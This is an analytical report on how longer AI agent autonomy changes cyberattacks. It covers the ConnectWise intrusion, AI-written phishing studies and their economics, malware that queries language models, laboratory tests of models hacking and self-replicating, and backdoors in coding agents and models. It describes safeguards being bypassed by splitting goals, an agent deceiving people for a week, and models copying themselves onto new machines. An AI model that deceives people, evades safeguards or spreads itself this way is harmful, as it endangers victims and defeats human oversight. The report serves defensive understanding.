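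Attackers also steal the AI access that their agents need. Mandiant handled several cases in 2026 in which intruders ran up AI bills on a victim's account, sometimes more than $100,000 in a day. Attackers also resell stolen access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. At those prices, the 100 million tokens that AISI allows for one attempt on a cyber range would cost $10 to $2,500. Amazon, whose decoy computers recorded ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November, described one campaign that funded its search for more AI keys with keys it had already stolen.

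### What happened at ConnectWise

The ConnectWise case is the largest on the list, and it shows how easily people exaggerate figures when they repeat them. ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other businesses' computer systems. In October 2026, Storm-0940 took over the credentials of several ConnectWise applications. Customers had given these applications access to their Microsoft 365 environments, so the attackers could sign in without any employee's password.

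Microsoft wrote that the group used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* cites a CyberScoop quotation in which the group used ARTEX "to reach" them. Several accounts of the FBI's alert say the attack gave access to more than 2,250 environments. But Microsoft said that most of the group's targeting failed and that a successful sign-in does not prove anyone took data.

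Microsoft's figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute was the peak rate of a separate part of the campaign, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. In that part, the attackers guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. All of the more than 151,000 guesses failed, and the accounts' protections locked out almost 98% of them. The sign-ins with stolen ConnectWise credentials were far more effective, but ran at a little over 50 a minute in the burst that Tom's Hardware describes.

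The security company Huntress has the best count of successes. By 17 October it had seen sign-in activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 customer environments, and more than 300 of those attempts succeeded. If the same proportion held for all 2,250, the total would be around 700, but nobody has published a final number.

It is also unclear how much of this the agents decided. The sign-ins went through the customers in sorted order a few seconds apart, which an ordinary program can do, and Huntress took the pattern as a sign of "a script working from a target list". The password guessing looks even less like an intelligent agent's work, because the attackers kept trying thousands of passwords against accounts that had already locked them out. After getting in, they changed permissions and added new credentials in some of the environments, and Microsoft says AI agents were operating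 on the group's behalf. But investigators don't know how the group stole the ConnectWise credentials that the rest of the attack depended on.

The ConnectWise attack was therefore probably at step 3 in its later stages. Nobody outside the group can place its decisive early stage on the scale. China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusation, according to *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026).

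### Familiar methods at greater speed

Investigators largely agree that AI has increased the scale of attacks more than it has changed the methods. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's Hultquist says attackers still mostly exploit known, unpatched vulnerabilities, but much faster and on a larger scale. Britain's NCSC reported on 24 November that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop. It found nothing new in the methods and said good security practice would stop nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The NCSC does not sell security products, so its agreement with Google is stronger evidence than another company's would be.

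Ankura (July 2026) described an AI-assisted attack on a large cloud environment that took roughly 72 hours to go from first access to broad control. The FBI's fastest ARTEX cases took under three hours, though a few cases chosen for their speed don't establish an average. A defender who notices an intruder the next morning can still stop a three-day attack, but a three-hour attack would already be over.

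The frameworks are fast but easy to notice. In Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026), Google's analysts say that the tools "trade stealth for velocity", because they send a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code. The analysts expect them to become quieter as the models improve. For now, the frameworks are much better suited to attackers who want to hit many poorly defended organisations, and don't mind being caught by better-defended ones, than to spies who need to stay in one network for a year.

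### What investigators can't see

The frameworks may also look noisy because quiet attacks are missing from the record. Google found exploit_agent because its operator left a server open. Amazon's evidence comes from agents that attacked its decoys. Storm-0940 drew attention with more than 151,000 failed logins. Anthropic saw the espionage campaign because it ran on Anthropic's model. A careful group that works slowly, secures its servers and runs an open-weight model on a private machine would appear in none of these reports.

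The same problem affects the dates. In September Google had seen no fully autonomous pipeline, but by November it had found a system that automated the break-in. Attackers may have made a big advance in those ten weeks, or Google may have come across one server it hadn't known about. According to Journal de l'Économie, the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, wrote in February 2026 that it knew of no attacks using AI against French organisations. Such attacks may still have happened without its knowledge.

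Estimates may also overstate AI's role. Investigators often infer AI's involvement from a script's style or an attack's speed, and some of those guesses will be wrong. Failed AI attacks attract less attention than successful ones, which makes agents look more effective than they are. After the PHP patches of 21 October, hundreds of exploits appeared online that looked like new threats but did not work when tested. Google thinks language models probably wrote them.

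Most of the detailed evidence comes from companies that sell defences, and the language in their reports is a poor guide to the pace of change. In May 2026 Google already described attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale", in September it described a gradual maturing, and in November it announced a significant threshold. The specific findings are more reliable than these broad claims, partly because they often weaken the companies' own case. Microsoft said that most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, and Google reported that the frameworks are easy to detect.

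None of these organisations has published the share of all intrusions that agents mostly run. To calculate it, investigators would need a representative sample of attacks and would have to establish who made the decisions in each one. They can rarely tell, because a victim's logs record what an intruder did and when, but not whether a person approved it first.

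## What does longer autonomy change for phishing?

Language models made phishing cheaper well before agents could work alone for long. By 2023, anyone could get a fluent, personal email from a chatbot in seconds. Agents can also research the target beforehand, answer replies, and keep a conversation going for days, with thousands of people at once. In experiments, AI-written emails have at best matched those of a skilled person. The larger change is in cost, which has fallen so far that criminals can now profit from targeting people and small firms that were not worth the effort before.

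### Emails written by AI and by people

The best-known experiments come from Fred Heiding of the Harvard Kennedy School and colleagues. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested phishing emails on 112 people. Up to 44% clicked the link in emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4, and up to 79% clicked the link in emails that people had written using a set of rules for persuasion. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent that handled every step of spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person. The agent searched the web for each target, compiled a profile, then wrote and sent an email based on it.

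The 101 volunteers, recruited around universities, thought they had signed up for targeted marketing emails. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for the agent's emails, and 56% for the agent's emails with human corrections. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports the same results.

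AI seemed to have caught up with the experts within a year, but each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rate for the agent's emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, an invitation to join a research project, while the agent wrote a different one for each person. The experiment therefore did not test the agent against a person who had researched every target.

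In a much larger field test, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) sent emails to all 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. Starting from only an email address, the software read the first five search results, built a profile, chose a plausible sender and wrote the message. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote to 100 people by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

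| Email | Sent | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by hand | 100 | 24.2% |
| Same text for everyone, by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Same text for everyone, by hand | 2,166 | 4.1% |

In the study by Czybik and colleagues, automatic personalisation probably raised the click rate by a factor of one and a half to two compared with generic emails sent to similar people. They conclude that it almost triples the rate, but this overstates the effect because the two kinds of email mostly went to different people. Only staff with some public information online could get a personalised email, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. When small groups of staff with public information were sent generic emails, click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% across the groups.

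The handwritten emails did more than twice as well as the automated ones, and even with only 100 of them the gap is too wide to be due to chance. The researchers deliberately used small open-weight models on their own machine, as a careful attacker might. A short trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles. The university had also told its staff to expect a phishing exercise. Stronger models would probably narrow the gap, but nobody has shown at this scale that they close it.

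### More research does not always help

An agent that researches its target for longer may not write a more convincing phishing email. At the German university, the employees with the most public information clicked about half as often as the others. When the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and drifted off the subject, so their emails included fewer concrete details about the person.

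The details in a phishing email also have to be right. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues showed 180 American workers simulated emails that drew on more and more facts about their jobs. Participants said they would click 31.9% of the time when an email used only their employer's name, and 43.0% of the time when it used a name, job title, duties, a colleague and a shared project. But one participant became suspicious of an email about lesson plans because their job involved none, and others doubted messages that their workplace would have sent by chat or phone. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), which built emails from people's public social media posts, found a similar pattern. Seven of the ten emails that readers found most suspicious were only weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. Participants in both studies judged example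 emails rather than messages in their own inboxes, so their ratings are weak evidence of how many would really click.

An agent that can work longer could check its facts before writing, for instance by confirming that a person still has the job listed on an old web page. This gain is plausible, but no published experiment has measured it.

Older people lose large sums to online fraud. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked on one. The experiment had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more dangerous. It also doesn't show that older people are harder to fool than the students and researchers in the 2024 experiment, because the emails were simple templates and the volunteers knew they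 were in a study about email.

Universities and independent researchers ran these tests, not security vendors, although one of Heiding's co-authors, Arun Vishwanath, works at a private firm, Avant Research Group.

### Conversations that last for days

Once a target replies, phishing becomes a longer task. The most relevant evidence comes from romance-baiting, a fraud in which a stranger befriends the victim over weeks of messages and then recommends a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), 22 people chatted by text for seven days with two partners they believed were human, one of which was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of participants and the human partner 18%. Participants also reported trusting the agent more.

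Those percentages amount to ten people against four. The partners recommended different apps, so one may have been more appealing. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and, unlike real victims, the participants had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day. Still, the agent kept up its false identity for a week with people who did not know they were talking to software.

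The agent mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon on METR's software tasks is about an hour. It could last a week because each reply is a short task and its scaffold summarised each day's chat for use on the next. Mistakes also do less damage in a conversation than in a break-in. When the agent forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted that. Models had enough autonomy for this kind of deception by early 2025.

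Phone calls leave less room for human help because nobody can review a sentence before the agent has to speak it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes ViKing, a system by Figueiredo and colleagues that connects a language model to synthetic speech and phone lines. In controlled experiments, it got people to reveal sensitive information at what the paper calls substantial rates. Another system, ScamAgent, remembers earlier turns of a conversation and breaks a harmful goal into parts that get past a model's safeguards. These experiments show that automated calls can work, but not how often they would succeed against people who had not volunteered for a study.

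### Why small targets become worth attacking

Czybik and colleagues report that Barracuda Networks, which sells email security, found that targeted emails make up only 0.1% of all phishing but play a part in 66% of data breaches. The obvious explanation for their rarity is the labour they take. Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes to research and write one email by hand, while their agent did it for about four cents. Members of the same group argue in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Schneier on Security) that full automation brings the cost of a targeted attack down to that of mass email.

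The effect on targets follows from a simple formula:

profit per target = p × G − c

A phishing attempt is profitable on average only if G, the criminal's gain from a payment, is greater than c / p, where c is the cost of the attempt and p is the chance that it ends in a payment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one phishing attempt in a hundred succeeds, whether a person or an agent makes it. If a person's time costs $20 per target and an agent costs $0.10, a target must be worth more than $2,000 for phishing by hand to be profitable, but only more than $10 with an agent.

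| Invented target | Gain if it works | Profit by hand | Profit with an agent | Profit with an agent that succeeds half as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $50,000 | $480.00 | $499.90 | $249.90 |
| Small shop | $1,500 | −$5.00 | $14.90 | $7.40 |
| Private person | $200 | −$18.00 | $1.90 | $0.90 |

The agent makes the shop and the private person profitable targets without any rise in the success rate, and they stay profitable if the rate halves. Against the large company, an agent that succeeds half as often would earn the criminal less, because $20 of skilled work brings in far more than $20. On these assumptions, a criminal would write to the company by hand and use the agent for everyone else. The German results fit this pattern, since the handwritten emails did better but took nine times as long.

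The example so far ignores the work that follows a reply. Suppose that 5% of targets answer and that a person then spends an hour, again worth $20, on each reply. Follow-up adds an average of $1 per target, ten times the cost of the agent's first message. The average profit from a private person falls from $1.90 to $0.90, and the less successful agent loses $0.10 per target. In a campaign against 100,000 people, 5,000 would reply, and answering them would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. If an agent handles each conversation for $0.50, follow-up costs 2.5 cents per target. The smallest targets therefore become worthwhile only when agents can take over the follow-up as well as the writing.

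Heiding and colleagues built a more detailed model of the same kind. They assume $136 per victim and take the share of clicks that lead to money from ordinary online marketing, because they lack data on crime. At the middle value, 2.35%, an AI attempt earns about $1.58, so the criminal recovers the estimated $16,120 cost of building the tool after 10,213 targets. Recovering it takes 54,123 targets at the lowest value, 0.6%, and 2,859 at the highest, 7.9%.

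The researchers conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. That figure depends partly on assuming that human experts spend half an hour on each target, although the experts in the experiment wrote one email for about 25 people. AI's advantage is much smaller when the targets have enough in common to receive the same email. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and the researchers warn that profits may shrink once people adapt.

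### AI in real phishing campaigns

The campaigns that investigators have described were much less autonomous than the experiments. In February 2026 Google reported on attackers who had used its Gemini model in late 2025. An unidentified group used it to find email addresses and account details, and soon afterwards sent phishing emails to all of those accounts, mainly in Ukraine and the defence sector. APT42, a group that works for the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or story that would get the person to respond. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to profile staff at defence and security companies.

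Google called part of this trend "rapport-building phishing", in which a model helps the attacker keep up a believable conversation before sending anything harmful. At the time, Google had seen criminals show interest in agents that automate targeted phishing, but had seen no evidence that anyone was using them.

Phishing was still only one part of the attackers' work in Google's September report. APT42 continued to use AI to research people and draft targeted messages, and had begun to develop attack tools with it, according to ynet's *גוגל*. The Chinese group that was trying out several companies' models for break-ins also used them to write phishing emails, Help Net Security reports. In November Google described a suspected North Korean group that approached cryptocurrency firms through recruiter profiles with AI-generated pictures, according to Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly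 Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks*. As far as the reports show, AI advised these groups or did single tasks for them, which is step 1 or 2.

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors forced to work for the gangs. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards had used ChatGPT every day to translate, polish or draft messages, usually by copying and pasting. Some gangs were testing whether AI could help one worker run several chats at once. The insiders reported no case of an agent running a whole scam. They said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than model access. Falling model prices could remove that obstacle.

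Automated conversations could be more common than these reports suggest, since an agent's friendly messages look like anyone else's. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' moderation tools on 250 simulated romance-baiting chats. The tools flagged some innocent remarks but did not detect the fraud in any of the chats.

### The Binance theft

The year's largest theft depended little on easily produced phishing messages. The Record reported in November that hackers had stolen about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026 and that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism's account of Binance's investigation describes months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed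 no AI.

The formula shows why the thieves could afford to work that way. If ten people had prepared the theft for six months at $100,000 a year each (again an invented figure), they would have cost $500,000. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of $6.3 billion is worth $6.3 million. The cost of labour never protected a target of that size, so making labour cheaper changes little. Agents might let one team prepare several such operations at once, but keeping up a false identity through months of contact with a security-conscious company is harder than doing so through a week of friendly chat.

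### What still stands in the attacker's way

Filters are an uncertain defence. When Czybik and colleagues ran their 3,949 emails through the university's commercial spam filter and security system, it flagged one. Heiding and colleagues had better results using a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the filter. It recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. However, the test included only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show how often such a filter would block real mail in an office that receives thousands of emails a day.

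Phishing-resistant login works no matter how convincing the message is. A passkey or hardware security key works only on the website where the user registered it, so even someone an agent has completely convinced has no password to type into a fake site. One-time codes are weaker because a caller can talk someone into reading them out. Passkeys and security keys protect only the login, so an agent can still persuade people to run a harmful program or send money.

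For payments, the useful checks take place outside the conversation. If a supplier asks a company to pay into a new account, an employee can call the supplier's number in the company's files. Even an agent with a perfect copy of the supplier's voice can't answer that call unless the attacker controls the line. Banks can also block payments. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's experiment had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but the bank declined the transaction.

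The thief must also collect the money and hide where it came from. In the scam compound that Gressel and colleagues examined most closely, 87% of the roughly 300 staff found victims and won their trust. The rest managed the operation, talked victims into paying, laundered the money and ran the technical systems. Insiders in every interview described the final stage as work for senior specialists, and the researchers expect people to keep doing it even if agents take over the chatting.

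Criminals do launder money on a huge scale. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years. But laundering costs money, which matters most for small thefts. Suppose that, in the invented example, collecting and hiding each payment costs $150. The agent's profit on the private person falls from $1.90 to $0.40 per target, and at $190 it disappears. The same $150 barely affects the profit from attacking the large company. Freezing suspicious accounts quickly would therefore give the most protection to people whom cheap agents have only just made profitable to attack.

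## What does longer autonomy change for adaptive malware?

Malware delivered by a phishing email still has to get past the security software on the victim's computer. Attackers can use AI for this by building adaptive malware, which queries a language model while it runs. They can also run an agent on their own machines that writes ordinary malware, monitors it and replaces it when defenders catch it. Investigators have found several programs that query a model, but most are prototypes that use it for a small task. Longer autonomy should help the agent far more than the adaptive malware, although nobody has yet documented an agent writing, monitoring and replacing malware on its own in a real attack.

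### Changing shape before AI

Early antivirus programs recognised malware by its signature, a distinctive stretch of code or a fingerprint calculated from the whole file. Changing a single character gives the file a new fingerprint, so malware authors began writing malware that changes its own appearance automatically. Akamai's *AI Malware* distinguishes two kinds. Polymorphic malware changes its identifying features, such as its file name or the key that scrambles its contents. Metamorphic malware rewrites its own code in every copy, so two copies behave identically but look unrelated. Virus writers had working polymorphic code by about 1990.

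Defenders responded by watching behaviour as well as code. However well it is disguised, ransomware has to open thousands of files to encrypt them, and a password stealer has to read the browser's password store. Endpoint protection looks for actions like these. To get past it, an attacker has to change what the malware does or make its actions resemble normal work.

Language models can produce hundreds of variants of one program and overwhelm tools that rely on signatures, as the security vendor Akamai warns, but metamorphic malware did the same without AI. The harder problem for an attacker is finding out which actions a particular defender notices.

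### A model inside the malware or an agent outside

Suppose malware has landed on a laptop at the imaginary freight company. If it uses a model, it sends a request over the internet, perhaps with a description of the laptop, and runs whatever instructions it gets back. Nobody has to direct it, and a scanner won't find the harmful instructions in the file because the model hasn't written them yet.

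An agent working from outside runs on the criminal's server, and the laptop holds only a program with no AI in it. The agent reads the program's reports and sends it new orders. When the program stops reporting, the agent tries to work out why, writes a different version and tests it on a private machine with similar security software. It also needs another way to deliver the new version, because it lost access to the laptop when it lost the program.

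| | Malware that consults a model | Agent outside the network |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A working key for a model service, or a computer strong enough to run a model | Long stretches of reliable work, a test machine and a connection to the victim |
| What it gains | It can act without an operator and handle machines its author did not foresee | It can change tactics as well as code, and defenders never get hold of the model's instructions |
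| What gives it away | Instructions and keys inside the file, and traffic to a model service | The malware's behaviour, its traffic to the attacker and every version that fails |

Defenders have begun to search for signs of AI built into malware. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes a tool from Cisco's threat research team, Talos. The tool is called CAIRN, a name it shares with one of the attack frameworks. It searches files' metadata for embedded instructions and the addresses of model services, without running the files. It also finds text that attackers plant to mislead AI scanners. Talos traced one such text to an instructor of security testers, and the text appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use.

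Ordinary malware written by an agent contains no model keys or prompts, so defenders have to look for stylistic signs of AI authorship. In Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026), Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security lists neat comments on every function, uniformly formatted log messages, and emojis. Compiling the code removes the comments, and deliberate obfuscation hides more. Kaye has not knowingly taken apart any malware written entirely by AI while at HUMAN Security. Such malware may be rare, or it may look like other malware.

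### The known specimens

| Malware | First reported | What the model does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LAMEHUG | July 2025 | Writes the commands that collect system details and documents | Used against Ukraine |
| PromptLock | August 2025 | Writes scripts that survey, copy and encrypt files | Academic prototype |
| PROMPTFLUX | November 2025 | Rewrites the malware's own code | Experimental |
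| QUIETVAULT | November 2025 | Searches the infected machine for more passwords and keys | Used in real attacks |
| HONESTCUE | February 2026 | Writes the part that fetches and runs further malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | February 2026 | Works out where to tap on a phone's screen | Possibly a proof of concept |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | September 2026 | Chooses the next step from a fixed list | Not seen in use |

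Google described the first four together in November 2025. PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware Google had seen query a language model during a live operation. APT28, a group that works for the Russian government, disguised the program as an image generator. While the victim made pictures, the program asked an open-weight Qwen model on Hugging Face for commands, ran them unchecked and sent the results to the attackers. Its requests were the same every time, so the attackers could have written the commands themselves. Using the model probably helped them disguise the malware.

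PROMPTFLUX used Google's Gemini to change its appearance, and one version requested a complete rewrite every hour. It is metamorphic malware that uses a model to rewrite its code, and it mainly threatens tools that detect malware by matching signatures. It was unfinished, as its developers had switched off the self-updating function in the code Google examined, and it could not break into a network. Google disabled the accounts behind it.

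Researchers at New York University built PromptLock as an experiment, though the security company ESET reported it as the first AI-driven ransomware. It shows that a model can write the working parts of ransomware on the spot, but it is not evidence that criminals were doing so.

The HONESTCUE malware sent Gemini a prompt for a short program that downloads and starts another one. It ran the resulting program in memory, so that stage left no file on the disk. Google notes that such a request would hardly look malicious out of context. One account uploaded many slightly different samples to VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus products. Google suspects that a single developer or small group was testing which versions antivirus software would catch.

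PROMPTSPY is the best case for a built-in model, because phones differ and no malware author can prepare for every screen layout. The malware sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap to keep the app in the list of recent apps. According to Paganini's *PromptSpy abuses Gemini AI to gain persistent access on Android* (2026), ESET found that the malware used AI only for this. The other functions listed in Computer Weekly's *PromptSpy Android malware may exploit Gemini AI*, such as recording the screen and capturing lock-screen data, are conventional. In May 2026 Google reported that the model receives its goal separately from the fixed instructions, so the attackers could probably give it other tasks. Android Authority cautions that PROMPTSPY may be only a proof of concept.

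CLOSEDQUORUM, malware analyzed by Talos, goes furthest in handing decisions to AI. It asks DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini in turn whether to steal data, inject code or establish persistence on the machine, and follows the majority. It therefore doesn't need a server to relay an operator's orders, so defenders lose an address they would normally block. But a short fixed rule could also choose among three prepared actions. The sample had dummy keys and a dummy address, so Talos confirmed the voting from the code and never saw the malware run against a target, according to Help Net Security.

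In February 2026 Google concluded that experiments of this kind had not fundamentally changed the threat. The samples since then give little reason to revise that conclusion, because only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT are confirmed to have been used, and both collect information that ordinary malware also collects.

### Malware that AI writes beforehand

Attackers have gone further in using AI to write malware before they send it. Google found two malware families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in Russia-linked attacks on Ukrainian organisations. A model had padded both with harmless code to hide the harmful part. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times only to look like an ordinary administrative script. Kaye also cites VoidLink, which the security company Check Point disclosed, as an example of malware written entirely by AI.

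Attackers' skill still affects the malware they make with AI. Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* summarises an analysis of prompts that attackers had left behind on computers. Some had got past models' safeguards and used AI as a malware engineer, while novices put together buggy programs. An agent that can run and repair its own code would remove many of those bugs, which is one way longer autonomy should help beginners.

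The remaining parts of the outside agent's job exist separately. Google saw attackers try out agents in deliberately vulnerable test environments, apparently to make AI-written attack code more reliable before using it. HONESTCUE's developer seems to have altered and retested samples by hand, a cycle an agent would automate. In October 2026, Cisco Talos reported real-world use of NIK C2, an AI-integrated framework for controlling infected machines. No published case involves an agent that combines these parts to notice a defence, rewrite its malware and send the new version back in without a person's help.

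### Can a model carry itself to new machines?

Malware that consults a commercial model stops adapting when the company cuts off its access. It could avoid this by bringing its own model and running it on the machines it infects. Researchers have tested this as self-replication, in which a model gets into another computer, installs a copy of a model there and leaves it able to continue.

Leading AI models did poorly in early tests of self-replication. In 2025 AISI tested seven of them on the separate skills involved. They did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install themselves on it and keep access.

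A year later, models could do the whole sequence in a laboratory. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), tested models against computers with planted weaknesses. A model had to exploit a flaw in a web application, find login details and start a copy of an open-weight Qwen model and its scaffold. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 did in 33% of attempts.

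Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and ran on a single data-centre chip, also reached 33%. The smaller model's success rate matters because each copy has to continue the attack without relying on the stronger model that made it. If defenders removed each copy after it had attacked three machines, a 33% success rate would produce about one new copy for each one removed (3 × 0.33 ≈ 1).

In June 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and ServiceNow presented a prototype worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. According to Clark's *Import AI 467*, the worm runs its AI model on the graphics chips of the machines it infects. The researchers said in Mogensen's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (2026) that the prototype could help people prepare for such malware. Some of the experts in Page's *You can't patch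 your way out of it* (2026) saw no cause for panic.

Most computers have no such chip. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) reports Anthropic's tests on cheaper hardware. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine kinds of machine. In a separate test, the much larger GLM-5.2 spread through eight simulated Android devices that had been deliberately left open to intrusion. It reached all eight in four trials and seven in the fifth.

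However, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* points out that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B rather than copying itself. GLM-5.2 was too large to fit on the devices, and no other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without its help.

They were also slow. Fifteen Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, jointly ran a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, an agent would need a month to write a million tokens. Anthropic estimates that the larger model would take 71 to 150 hours to set up one new host, compared with 28 to 51 hours for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen. An ordinary worm can infect tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

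Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work, but that total makes the threat look too remote because the copies would work in parallel. At one doubling every three days, one copy would become two million after about 21 doublings, or about two months. That assumes that every copy succeeds and nobody interferes, which no test supports.

Zhou and Freeman project that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical pace. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a paper from November, gives this projection some support. It tested whether models could write a self-replicating program whose copies could also replicate. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. All 18 smaller or compressed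 models run locally failed. Writing a replicator is also easier than getting it into a defended machine.

### Which design gains more from longer tasks

Malware that consults a model requests one small thing at a time, such as a command, a rewritten script or a place to tap on the screen. PROMPTSTEAL's model, from 2024, was already good enough for this. An outside agent has to connect many such steps over hours or days and detect when one has failed, so longer autonomy should help outside agents first.

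METR's curve gives a rough idea of the difference. The figures below compare a time horizon of one hour, typical of the best models in early 2025, with the 27 hours of November 2026. They use the steepness from the Claude Opus 4.5 example (β = 0.58).

| Task | Success with a 1-hour horizon | Success with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute request | 81% | 97% |
| Eight-hour cycle of diagnosing, rewriting and testing | 23% | 67% |

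The 67% is based on software tasks with quick scoring, so it is probably too high for an attack. The short request was already likely to work, and malware can easily repeat it when it fails.

Malware's dependence on a model service gives attackers another reason to prefer an outside agent. Once a defender finds a key inside a piece of malware, the company that issued the key can disable every copy that uses it. Attackers have anticipated this. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it new keys, but only through a control server that defenders can block. CLOSEDQUORUM uses four providers, which might keep it going if one shut it out. QUIETVAULT relies on AI tools that the victim has already installed, so blocking the attacker's accounts would not stop it. An outside agent can run on an open-weight model on the attacker's own hardware, as exploit_agent partly did, and no company can then cut it off.

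Size is a further obstacle for malware that carries its own model. Stored at four bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, more than 800 times the size of the 16.4-megabyte program CLOSEDQUORUM. Many office computers could not run it at a useful speed, and sending it to hundreds of them would be easy to notice. Smaller models keep improving, so this obstacle will shrink.

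The risk of detection is less decisive. A request to a model service would stand out on a factory controller but not on an office laptop whose owner uses a chatbot all day. The outside agent also risks detection because it has to stay in contact with its malware, and each version that security software catches gives defenders another sample to study.

Test evidence is mixed. The tool-building AISI saw in its Zero Energy range is close to what an outside agent would have to do. But evasion barely improved between models in Irregular's small set of challenges, so longer autonomy may give an agent more attempts to avoid detection without making it much better at doing so.

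A built-in model would have the advantage where an outside agent can't reliably reach, such as a network with no internet connection or unfamiliar devices with an unreliable link to the attacker. Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid, in which ordinary code does the routine work and uses a model only when it encounters something unexpected. That would avoid most of the slowness in Anthropic's tests.

Most attackers don't need either design yet, because they can get in through known, unpatched flaws. Kaye still finds malware containing example code copied from the internet, with the placeholder names left in, alongside disguise tools that existed before AI. Help Net Security reports that in September 2026 Google named the price of the best models and of computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI.

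An outside agent would earn back that cost mainly against well-defended organisations, where ordinary malware gets caught.

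## What does longer autonomy change for persistent backdoors?

Agents can already create hidden ways back into a system, and they keep records that let them resume an attack days later. But no published case shows an agent keeping hidden access for months without a person directing it, and today's attack tools are too easy to detect to do this. Longer autonomy has changed more for victims, because companies now let coding agents work for hours with broad permissions, and attackers have started hiding backdoors in those agents' settings and software. Researchers have also shown that an attacker could plant a backdoor in the model itself.

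### Staying in is a different job

Keeping access takes weeks or months, gives an intruder less feedback than breaking in, and depends more on staying unnoticed than on speed. Suppose, for illustration, that each action inside a network has a one-in-a-thousand chance of alerting someone. An intruder who takes ten actions a day has a 50% chance of going unnoticed for 69 days, while for an agent that takes 2,000 a day, the same chance covers only about eight hours.

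The best backdoors are therefore inactive almost all the time. A common kind is the webshell, a script that an attacker leaves on a web server. MITRE's *Server Software Component* (2019) describes webshells as a gateway into the network behind the server. Microsoft (2026) found attackers using webshells that stay inactive while the website runs normally and respond only when the attacker sends a hidden signal.

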